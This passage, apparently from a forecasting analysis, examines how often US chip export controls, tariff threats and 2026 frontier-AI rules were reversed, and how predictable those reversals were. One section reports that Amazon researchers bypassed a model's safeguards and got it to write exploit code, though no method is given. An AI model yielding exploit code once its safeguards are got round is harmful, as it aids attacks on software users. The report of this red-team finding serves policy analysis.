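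Even an erratic leader is unlikely to reverse a commitment over a short period. A 30 per cent chance of reversal each year comes to about 3 per cent a month, so a company that needs an export licence to hold for four weeks faces little risk from the leader's temperament alone. For forecasts a few months ahead, *r* matters most, along with any scheduled event that might raise it, such as a summit or a trade deadline. Forecasters can mostly ignore succession unless an election is due or the leader is ill.

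Over ten years, the erratic autocrat's commitment has about a 3 per cent chance of surviving, even if the leader stays in power. For a steady autocrat who stays for the whole decade, the chance is 60 per cent. If the same autocrat is old and certain to leave during the decade, it falls to 0.60 × 0.4, or 24 per cent. In a democracy that changes leaders twice in the decade, it is 0.60 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 29 per cent. For a long agreement, a forecaster therefore needs to know the leader's age and health, who is likely to take over, and which groups that person will depend on.

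The formula simplifies real politics. A leader who is losing support may reverse a policy to win back allies, so the risks of reversal and removal can rise together. They can also fall together. If investment treaties help autocrats stay in office, as Arias and colleagues found, signing one lowers *q* and so slightly improves the treaty's chances of lasting. *r* is also unlikely to stay constant. A commitment that has lasted five years under the same leader is probably one the leader wants to keep, so its chance of reversal next year should be lower than at the start.

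## How often US chip export controls and tariff threats are reversed

The yearly chances of reversal in those examples are invented, but the record of American policy on AI chips is long enough to suggest real ones. Two administrations have run the same controls on sales to China since October 2022. The Biden administration kept tightening them, while the Trump administration has changed direction four times in just under two years, although under a stricter definition only two or even one of those changes counts as a reversal. Trump's tariff threats are far more numerous, and they show how often he does what he says he will.

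### Decisions on AI chips since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes American export rules. The table lists the main chip decisions that BIS made or that the White House made for it. It excludes the export controls that Commerce applied to AI models in June 2026.

| Date | Decision | Who decided, and how | What came before | Official reason |
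|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | First broad limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | BIS, by regulation | Rivalry over AI and military power | Deny China chips critical for military advantage |
| 17 Oct 2023 | Wider limits on both | BIS, by regulation | Loopholes in the 2022 rule | Close the loopholes |
| 2 Dec 2024 | New limits on memory chips and more equipment | BIS, by regulation | Gaps in the earlier rules | Impair China's ability to make advanced chips |
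| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing, with countries in tiers | BIS, by regulation | Biden's last days in office | Let AI spread abroad under secure conditions |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Trump administration, by letter to Nvidia | Tariff escalation and China's new rare earth controls | National security; from July, bargaining power |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | BIS, by announcement | Protests from industry and partner countries | The rule would stifle innovation and strain relations with partners |
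| 14 July 2025 | Return of H20 sales | White House, by assurances to Nvidia | A meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive; a magnet shortage | Obtain magnets; keep Chinese developers on American technology |
| Aug 2025 | 15% of revenue from certain chips goes to the government | Trump, by a deal with Nvidia and AMD | Talks over licences and trade | Easing controls would free up magnets |
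| 30 Sept 2025 | Affiliates Rule: limits on firms at least half owned by blacklisted ones | BIS, by regulation | A draft already pending in July | Close a loophole for subsidiaries |
| 10 Nov 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | BIS, by regulation | Trade truce with Beijing | Carry out the truce |
| 8 Dec 2025 | Sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25% fee | Trump, by announcement | Months of lobbying by Nvidia | Strengthen national security |
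| 13 Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licences | BIS, by regulation | Trump's December announcement | Strengthen American technology |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Two more months' suspension of the Affiliates Rule | BIS, by regulation | Trade talks in September | None in the notice |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries | Treasury and the National Security Council, through a BIS regulation | A scandal at Nvidia and reports of smuggling | Stop China avoiding controls through remote access |

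The Biden-era rules followed a routine, and a Chinese buyer could safely have expected each one to be stricter than the last, even without knowing the details in advance. BIS described the October 2023 rules as reinforcing those of 2022, and it later published corrections to them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's note on the 2023 rules, mentions press reports that updates would come at least once a year. The next large update came 14 months later and created eight new categories of controlled goods and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024).

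The government still made these decisions quickly and with little consultation. As JD Supra noted, part of the 2022 rule took effect the day BIS released it. Export controls are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first, so companies often comment on a rule that already binds them.

After January 2025, the United States used more varied instruments. Nvidia received the H20 ban in a letter on the day the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent. By July, BIS had still not published a supporting regulation, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia made the change in policy public in a press release, which said the White House had assured it of licences.

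Officials then disagreed about why they had made the change. They now described the original ban as a bargaining chip, which Rhodium notes nobody in the administration had said before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the return of the H20 as a concession in exchange for rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Lutnick also argued that sales would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Anyone who had taken the April ban as a settled judgement about national security would have expected it to last much longer than three months.

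Trump announced H200 sales to China on 8 December 2025, and the regulation followed 36 days later, when BIS began reviewing each licence application instead of presuming it would refuse. According to Butler's *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China*, the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. China may receive no more than half the volume made for the American market, and an independent laboratory must test the chips first. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controls should change with technology and that controlled sales would strengthen the American industry.

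The November 2026 rule tightened controls. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia, which let them use the chips without importing them. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. They also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing it.

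### Counting the reversals

In the main count, a reversal is a decision, made before any stated end date, that loosens a control the government had announced or put in force, or tightens one it had loosened. Tightening an existing control further does not count, nor does adding a fee or condition. A regulation that carries out an announced reversal does not count as a second one.

Four decisions count as reversals: the end of enforcement of the Diffusion Rule, the return of the H20, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and the approval of the H200. The hardest decision to classify is the November 2026 rule, which brought back licensing for countries such as Malaysia after BIS had dropped it. BIS had said in May 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion Rule, so the main count treats the new rule as the delayed replacement rather than a reversal.

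| Counting rule | Oct 2022 to Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 to Dec 2026 | Yearly rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: adds bans on chips designed to comply with earlier rules, and the November 2026 rule | 1 | 6 | 0.4 and 3.2 |
| Main count | 0 | 4 | 0 and 2.1 |
| Strict: only reversals of an administration's own decisions | 0 | 2 | 0 and 1.1 |
| Strictest: also requires a published regulation at both steps | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0.5 |

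The broad count includes the H20 ban, because Nvidia had designed that chip to be legal in China. It also includes the Biden administration's October 2023 ban on the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule.

There is a good case for the strict count. Trump's decision to drop Biden's Diffusion Rule resembles his revocation of Biden's AI order, which the election explains without erratic leadership. Leaving out changes to Biden's policies removes the Diffusion Rule and the H200 approval, so the reversals of the H20 ban and the Affiliates Rule remain. The H20 ban began with a letter and ended with assurances. Only the reversal of the Affiliates Rule, which lasted 41 days, went from one published regulation to another.

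With so few events, some of the difference between the administrations could be chance. The Trump period makes up 45 per cent of the whole period. If reversals were equally likely at any time, the chance of all four falling under Trump would be 0.45 to the fourth power, or about 4 per cent. For two reversals it would be 20 per cent, and for one, 45 per cent. The evidence that reversals became more frequent is therefore fairly good on the main count and weak on the strict ones. The 4 per cent figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because some of the reversals came out of the same negotiations with Beijing and were not independent.

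The starting date also favors Biden. Rhodium describes the October 2022 controls as a paradigm shift, so a count that began a month earlier could add a large reversal to his administration's total. But including software would add another reversal to the Trump administration's total, even under the strict rule, because the administration restricted exports of chip-design software in 2025 and soon lifted the restrictions.

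The rate of two reversals a year covers the whole field, so to estimate the chance that any one control will be reversed, a forecaster also needs to know how many controls were at risk and for how long. The table contains six: the limits on chips, equipment and memory, the Diffusion Rule, the H20 ban and the Affiliates Rule. A seventh, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), sets out how chip factories should check whom they are really supplying. From Trump's inauguration until its reversal or early December 2026, each control lasted between 41 days and nearly two years, and together they lasted about 7.2 years. Four reversals in 7.2 years is about 0.56 per control per year, which would give a typical control a 57 per cent chance of surviving a year.

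That average covers two very different groups. The limits on equipment and memory and the checks by chip factories have had no reversal in a combined 5.6 years, while the other four controls all had one within a combined 1.6 years. In July 2025, Rhodium proposed a distinction that partly fits this split, between *foundational* controls, meant to hold back China's own chip production, and *transactional* ones, which the administration uses to bargain. Rhodium expected the equipment controls to stay. But it also listed the draft Affiliates Rule among the measures for containing China, and the administration used that rule to bargain within six weeks of publishing it.

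### Decisions that Commerce did not carry out

A count of reversals misses cases where the leader decides and nothing happens. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The account rests on six high-level sources, who say Lutnick held up the action each time.

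On 5 November, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials took the dispute to the Oval Office. Trump called Elon Musk, heard Lutnick warn of a trade war with China, and told the group to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to change his mind about the limits.

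The dispute centred on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that other departments wanted to add to the Entity List, Commerce's blacklist of foreign buyers. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence it had sent chips to China illegally. Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. But Catalini and Rugaber report in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* that Bessent complained publicly about the delay, saying "Commerce has the pen" and that his deputy had been pushing for months. The evidence for the delay is therefore strong, but the account of private meetings depends on anonymous officials who appear to have opposed Lutnick.

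If that story is right, it is better evidence for the "last visitor" argument than Suharto's conflicting promises in 1997, because a named adviser repeatedly saw the president and a decision then stalled, though the story doesn't give the dates of the meetings. It also counts against the view that one person is easy to predict, because a forecaster who knew in May that Trump wanted a crackdown would still have been wrong about policy for six months.

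Commerce carried out looser rules much faster than stricter ones. It took 36 days to publish the H200 rule. When it finally issued the November 2026 rule, it unusually stated in its press release that Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that, by then, Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year. The Diffusion Rule had also gone without a replacement for 18 months. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Korea Times, 2026), a Reuters report, says that this delay let restricted chips worth billions of dollars reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

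The new rule may run into the same problem. Wang (2026) writes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

### Tariff threats and the "TACO" claim

Trump threatens tariffs far more often than he changes chip rules, so forecasters have more tariff cases to learn from. In January 2026 Nicole Gorton-Caratelli and Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics reviewed 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations since the November 2024 election. Trump had followed through on about a quarter, according to Treasury & Risk (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's report. He had either withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43 per cent, and he sometimes declared a win as he backed down.

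That is about 12 threats carried out and 21 withdrawn or still pending. The other 16 presumably include tariffs Trump imposed in part and investigations still under way. Excluding them would raise the follow-through rate to 12 in 33, or 36 per cent, while counting them all as carried out would raise it to 57 per cent. The tally also groups abandoned threats with recent ones that he had not had time to act on. "One in four" is therefore the share he had completed by late January 2026, and the final share could be higher.

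Many people call this pattern "TACO", short for "Trump always chickens out". The *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong coined the term to describe investors who sold assets when Trump threatened tariffs and bought them back when he retreated, according to the South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump carries out only 1 in 4 tariff threats*. Trump carried out a dozen of the 49 threats, so "always" is wrong. Gorton-Caratelli and Kennedy found that he mostly retreated from the threats that attracted the most attention, especially those that would have raised the average tariff sharply or endangered the truce with China.

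In August 2025 Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on computer chips without saying when it would start, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had not taken effect by the end of the year.

Bloomberg does not seem to have updated its tally, but others have tracked the same pattern. About 18 months into the term, the trade specialist William Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *The Emperor's Wardrobe Malfunction* that Trump still rarely carried out his more extreme threats. Trump had quickly forgotten threats against Canada over wildfire smoke and against Spain over its lack of help in his war with Iran. He did impose tariffs on Brazil, but with so many exemptions that Reinsch expected little effect. Canada then became a clearer exception to the pattern when Trump signed five proclamations on trade with the country on 8 September 2026, three of which banned certain imports outright (McClelland and Wong,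 2026, *TPC Tariff Tracker*).

The follow-through rate depends heavily on what counts as one threat. If a president threatens the same country five times and then imposes the tariff, he has carried out either one threat out of one or one out of five. MUFG's *Torrid Pace of Trump Tariff Announcements Continue into 2026* (2026) counts every new threat and announcement. York and Kraschel's Tax Foundation article, *Liberation Day Was One Year Ago*, counts changes to tariff policy after Trump's first large increases in April 2025. The Watson School's *Global Linkages Lab launches TiRADE, a free database of US tariff statements* describes the most detailed count, a public database that records each time Trump attached a number to a tariff.

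| Count | What it includes | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | Threats and new trade investigations | Nov 2024 to Jan 2026 | 49 |
| MUFG | New threats and announcements | First year in office | One every 3 to 4 days |
| York and Kraschel | Changes to tariff policy | After early April 2025 | More than 50 |
| Watson School | Every tariff rate Trump stated | Jan 2025 to Oct 2026 | Nearly 750 |

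Most of the 50 tariff changes York and Kraschel counted would not count as reversals under the rule used for chips. They include increases, cuts, new exemptions and newly covered products, so many only revised a detail. But together they lowered the average rate importers actually faced from 21.5 per cent at its peak to 13.6 per cent by the end of 2025, without any announcement that the policy had ended.

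Importers also paid less than half the announced tariff rates in 2025, according to *The gap between statutory and actual tariff rates* (Smith, 2026). A forecaster who correctly predicted that a tariff would take effect could still have badly overestimated its cost.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs, ruling that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorize them. He soon turned to other laws, and Bloomberg's *Charting the Global Economy* (2026) reported plans to raise a global tariff to 15 per cent "where appropriate". The court changed which tariffs were in force but not what the president wanted, much as the Senate had done with state AI rules.

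### Which changes outsiders could have foreseen

Watching the stock market, as the TACO claim suggests, is little help in predicting chip decisions. Accounts of those decisions point to lobbying by Nvidia and bargaining with Beijing, and none names a market fall as the trigger.

| Decision | Lobbying | Bargaining with Beijing | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 ban | No sign of it | Yes | Security concerns |
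| End of Diffusion Rule enforcement | Yes | No sign of it | Complaints from partner countries |
| Return of the H20 | Yes | Yes | |
| 15% revenue share | Yes | Yes | |
| Affiliates Rule | No sign of it | Unclear | A plan BIS had prepared for months |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | No sign of it | Yes | |
| H200 approval | Yes | Unclear | |
| November 2026 rule | Nvidia had pushed the other way | Unclear | The scandal and pressure from other departments |

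Lobbying preceded three of the four reversals, but it may be of limited use as a warning sign because companies lobby all the time. In Caputo and Curi's account, Huang had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips to China was good for security, but his influence then became a liability. In their account, he resigned in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent, and China denied the spying allegations. Few forecasters could have predicted this, although they could have known that other departments already wanted stricter rules.

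Almost any decision can be explained afterwards as bargaining with Beijing, just as it can be explained by the gains of a ruling clique. On 9 November BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. A week later, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, BIS tightened the rules on data centres. The extension looks like a friendly gesture before a summit, and the tightening looks like pressure. The Korea Times notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings. That may be a real pattern, but a forecaster could not have used it to predict which controls he would tighten and which he would leave alone.

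Rhodium's July 2025 analysis is useful because it was published before most of the decisions. Rhodium warned that the logic behind the return of the H20 could lead to sales of more advanced chips, and the H200 approval followed five months later. It also listed the Affiliates Rule as pending and said that countries such as Malaysia and Singapore might face stricter licensing because of remote access. These were good judgments, but Rhodium gave no probabilities or dates and left open whether the return of the H20 was a one-off deal or a lasting shift. The analysis would have helped a company decide which changes to prepare for, but not when to expect them.

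For tariffs, knowing that Trump usually drops his most extreme threats improves a forecast only moderately. If half his threats are extreme, and he carries out 10 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest, a forecaster who uses those two rates gets a Brier score of about 0.17, against 0.19 for one who says 25 per cent every time. The improvement depends on deciding which threats are extreme before knowing what happened to them.

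Investors and foreign governments also seem to have learned the pattern. By early 2026, markets and company executives were mostly shrugging off new threats. Reinsch found that foreign governments had stopped panicking and often signed vague agreements that they did not intend to carry out fully. If falling share prices used to make Trump retreat, calmer markets put less pressure on him to do so. The measures against Canada could be an early sign of that, although one case is not enough to tell. Chatham House's *Trump's summer of tariffs means trade uncertainty is here to stay* (August 2026) predicted that trade policy would remain unpredictable.

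Decisions with a fixed date are easier to plan for. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule now runs to 10 January 2027. China has extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American companies and other bodies for two months from 10 November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links that extension to the September trade talks. Each side therefore has a reason to extend again if the other does. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until about 17 February to obtain a licence under the new rule. A forecaster can assign probabilities to the outcomes at both deadlines now, and can learn more about the second by watching whether Commerce starts processing applications.

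## US rules on frontier AI models in 2026

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on frontier AI models. On 2 June he signed almost the same order, which made government review of such models voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used the export law behind its chip controls against two models made by the American company Anthropic, which switched both off worldwide. Reporters and lawyers followed these events closely enough that we can check what outsiders knew before each step and what each of the three views would have led them to expect.

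### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about it, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026). Officials then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. Most of it required agencies to protect their own computer systems. Section 3 required them to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release.

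On Wednesday 20 May, the president seemed almost certain to sign the order. The press had reported its contents, and the White House was inviting the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

Trump had spoken since Wednesday night with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly told Trump that some in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and help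 China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

Over the next week and a half, Axios thought it unclear whether or when the government would act, and Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote on 26 May that the direction of policy was "anyone's guess". They also reported that Bessent's faction still wanted the order, and that more than 60 of Trump's political allies, led by Steve Bannon, had asked him to go further and make testing mandatory. White House aides privately told some AI companies that they expected Trump to sign a framework eventually but did not know when. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the proposal. Trump approved it on the evening of Monday 1 June, after a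 meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it the next day without a ceremony. A White House spokesperson said the order balanced "innovation and security".

The lobbying firm BGR compared the signed order with the leaked draft and found only two notable differences. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and it adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials to consult. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, suggests that Sacks won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) calls the signed text "nearly identical" to the draft.

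The shorter window was still a real concession. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. A developer that waited 90 days could have fallen several releases behind.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

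Two days later, on 11 June, there was little public sign of trouble. The framework was not due until 1 August, and the White House had said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Senator Bernie Sanders had complained that the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans" (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

Anthropic, however, seemed a likely target. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On the day Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that officials could "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic.

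At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it cut off access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

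Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, raised the concern. Its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. Sacks, defending the government, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

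The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious security failures, and computing power for testing.

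Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also says that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a reason to play down the danger. But if its account is right, the bypass alone does not explain why Commerce restricted these two models and left the others on sale.

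### The limits on GPT-5.6

Rozenshtein's article of 15 June cited reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models. Ten days later, news broke that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration was not becoming more heavy-handed.

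OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had expected to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies had access when the preview opened on 26 June. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed to the limits as the quickest route to a wide release, but did not want this process to "become the long-term default".

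OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The government cleared one on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said Fable 5 might have to stay locked down for a few weeks, and it was unavailable for 19 days. People inside the negotiations could evidently forecast them fairly well.

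### A framework that nobody can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to finish the framework, and on 3 August an official said they had. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Some secrecy was predictable because the order had provided for a classified test of models' hacking abilities, but it had not provided for keeping the whole framework secret.

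By September, groups from the left and the right were jointly asking the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the framework but most developers of open-source models had not seen it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, or whether a company under review could share its model with a foreign government.

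### What each view would have forecast

The table gives a rough forecast from each view on the last day before the news of each step became public.

| Question and date | If one-person rule is erratic | If a single leader is easy to read | If institutions and circumstances dominate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Trump sign tomorrow? (20 May) | Probably, with a real risk of a late change | Doubtful, because he dislikes regulation | Yes, because officials have finished the text | Called off |
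| Will he sign a similar order soon? (1 June) | Could go either way | No, or only a much weaker one | Yes, because more models like Mythos are coming | Signed, with a shorter window |
| Will the government block Fable 5? (11 June) | Possible at any time, but unlikely this week | If it blocks anyone, it will be Anthropic | Not before the framework exists | Blocked the next day |
| Will OpenAI be free to launch GPT-5.6 widely? (24 June) | Unclear | Yes, because OpenAI has stayed on good terms with the White House | No, because the model is as capable as Mythos | About 20 approved companies |
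| Will agencies finish the framework on time? (31 July) | Perhaps not | Only if Trump or his circle wants it | Yes, and they will publish it | Finished, but secret |

Forecasters who emphasised circumstances would have best predicted the general direction of policy. They would have missed the cancellation, but they would still have expected an order and limits on OpenAI. Forecasters who relied on Trump's known dislike of regulation, which had also led him to revoke Biden's AI order, would have been right about 21 May but wrong twelve days later. Expecting erratic policy would have helped mainly by keeping forecasters from being 95 per cent sure that a signing ceremony would take place.

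These forecasts are easier to write now than they would have been at the time, and a supporter of any view could argue for different entries. The steps are also connected, since Commerce's treatment of Anthropic probably made OpenAI more willing to accept limits. The table is therefore weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance.

### The last caller or security pressure

Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded from the cancelled ceremony that American AI policy depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". The events of 21 May fit this well. Neither the agencies' text nor the threat from models like Mythos had changed overnight, so the calls are the most likely reason for the delay. The one substantial change in the final order, the shorter window, also addressed a complaint from Sacks and AI companies.

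But the calls delayed the order by only twelve days. Trump may still have followed whoever spoke to him last, if Wiles and Bessent were the next people to reach him. As with Suharto's visitors, testing this explanation requires cases in which the last caller failed to persuade the leader. The meeting of 1 June is not a clear example because, although Sacks took part and Trump signed anyway, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks had dropped his opposition once the window was 30 days.

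The theory explains the withdrawal of Fable 5 less well. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter, and Amazon had taken its concerns to Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Accounts of that week centre on cabinet members, not Trump, so the letter may not strictly have been a personalised decision, even though it bypassed normal procedure. When a member of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler instead cited the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that no such review was needed.

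On the other reading, the substance of policy barely changed and security pressure drove the result. The two drafts and the treatment of GPT-5.6 support this. If the government had only wanted to punish Anthropic, it would have had no reason to limit a cooperating rival. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats the order and the letter as parts of one shift towards handling frontier AI as a national security matter.

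But security pressure does not explain the delay, because it was as strong on 21 May as on 2 June. It also does not explain why Anthropic received a compulsory order and OpenAI a request. One possible reason is that OpenAI agreed to delay its launch, whereas Anthropic's model was already on sale. Another is the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, so hostility is hard to rule out as a motive.

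Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* offers a third interpretation, closer to the neo-royalist view that a small circle around the leader trades access for loyalty. It notes that the order lets the government and the developers choose "trusted partners" with no published criteria, and argues that this allows both sides to control the market. The exclusion of open-source developers from the framework fits that argument, but the 20-company limit on GPT-5.6 fits it less well, since a favoured firm is unlikely to have asked for such a limit.

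On balance, security pressure explains the final policy better than the calls do, though the calls better explain its timing. On 22 May, a forecaster would have had good reasons to say that Trump would probably sign some kind of review order by the end of the summer, but no good public basis for choosing 2 June.

### Why "voluntary" was a poor guide

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that "nothing in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Read literally, this means only that section 3 creates no new power, and it does not affect any power that officials already have under other laws. Many readers nonetheless took it as a promise that the government would not block releases.

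The Commerce Department claimed the power to apply export controls to advanced AI models under a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. Lawyers thought these authorities were a poor fit. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that under three of the department's own advisory opinions, remote use of software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's apparent theory "a considerable stretch".

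The letter's legal weakness made little difference in the short run. A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A forecaster who correctly saw that the letter was vulnerable in court would still have been wrong to expect a court to restore the models within days.

The text was also misleading about who would act. It gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and only a part in consultations to Commerce, but ten days later Commerce took the strongest action.

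Commentators have since debated whether the United States now has a de facto licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it does. It says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, agrees, although he thought the order was a mistake because it went too far. When Trump signed it, Ball argued that the voluntary programme was really compulsory, and on 26 June he wrote in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that this analysis "has proven correct".

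Ball correctly predicted the outcome, but not how it would happen. Commerce acted under export law before the programme existed.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its own limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Mayer Brown says Commerce may have been addressing the hacking abilities of particular models rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. A normal licensing system would also publish its criteria, and Ball doubts that even the administration knew what it wanted companies to do.

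Kessler's testimony to Congress in July casts doubt on whether the review is voluntary in practice. He said companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the order. A developer may legally decline the review, but it then risks an export control. It is less clear whether every frontier model now needs approval in practice, because the framework that would determine which models count is secret.

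### Questions that resolve on legal wording

Forecasting questions need a clear rule for deciding the answer, and official documents seem to offer one. The events of 2026 show how far an answer based on documents can differ from what companies and their customers experience:

| Question | Answer from the documents | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need permission to release a frontier model? | No, the review is voluntary | Anthropic lost two released models, and OpenAI waited for clearance |
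| Is the government's time with a model limited to 30 days? | Yes, but only before its release to trusted partners | OpenAI spent about a month showing GPT-5.6 to officials, then 12 days in a limited preview |
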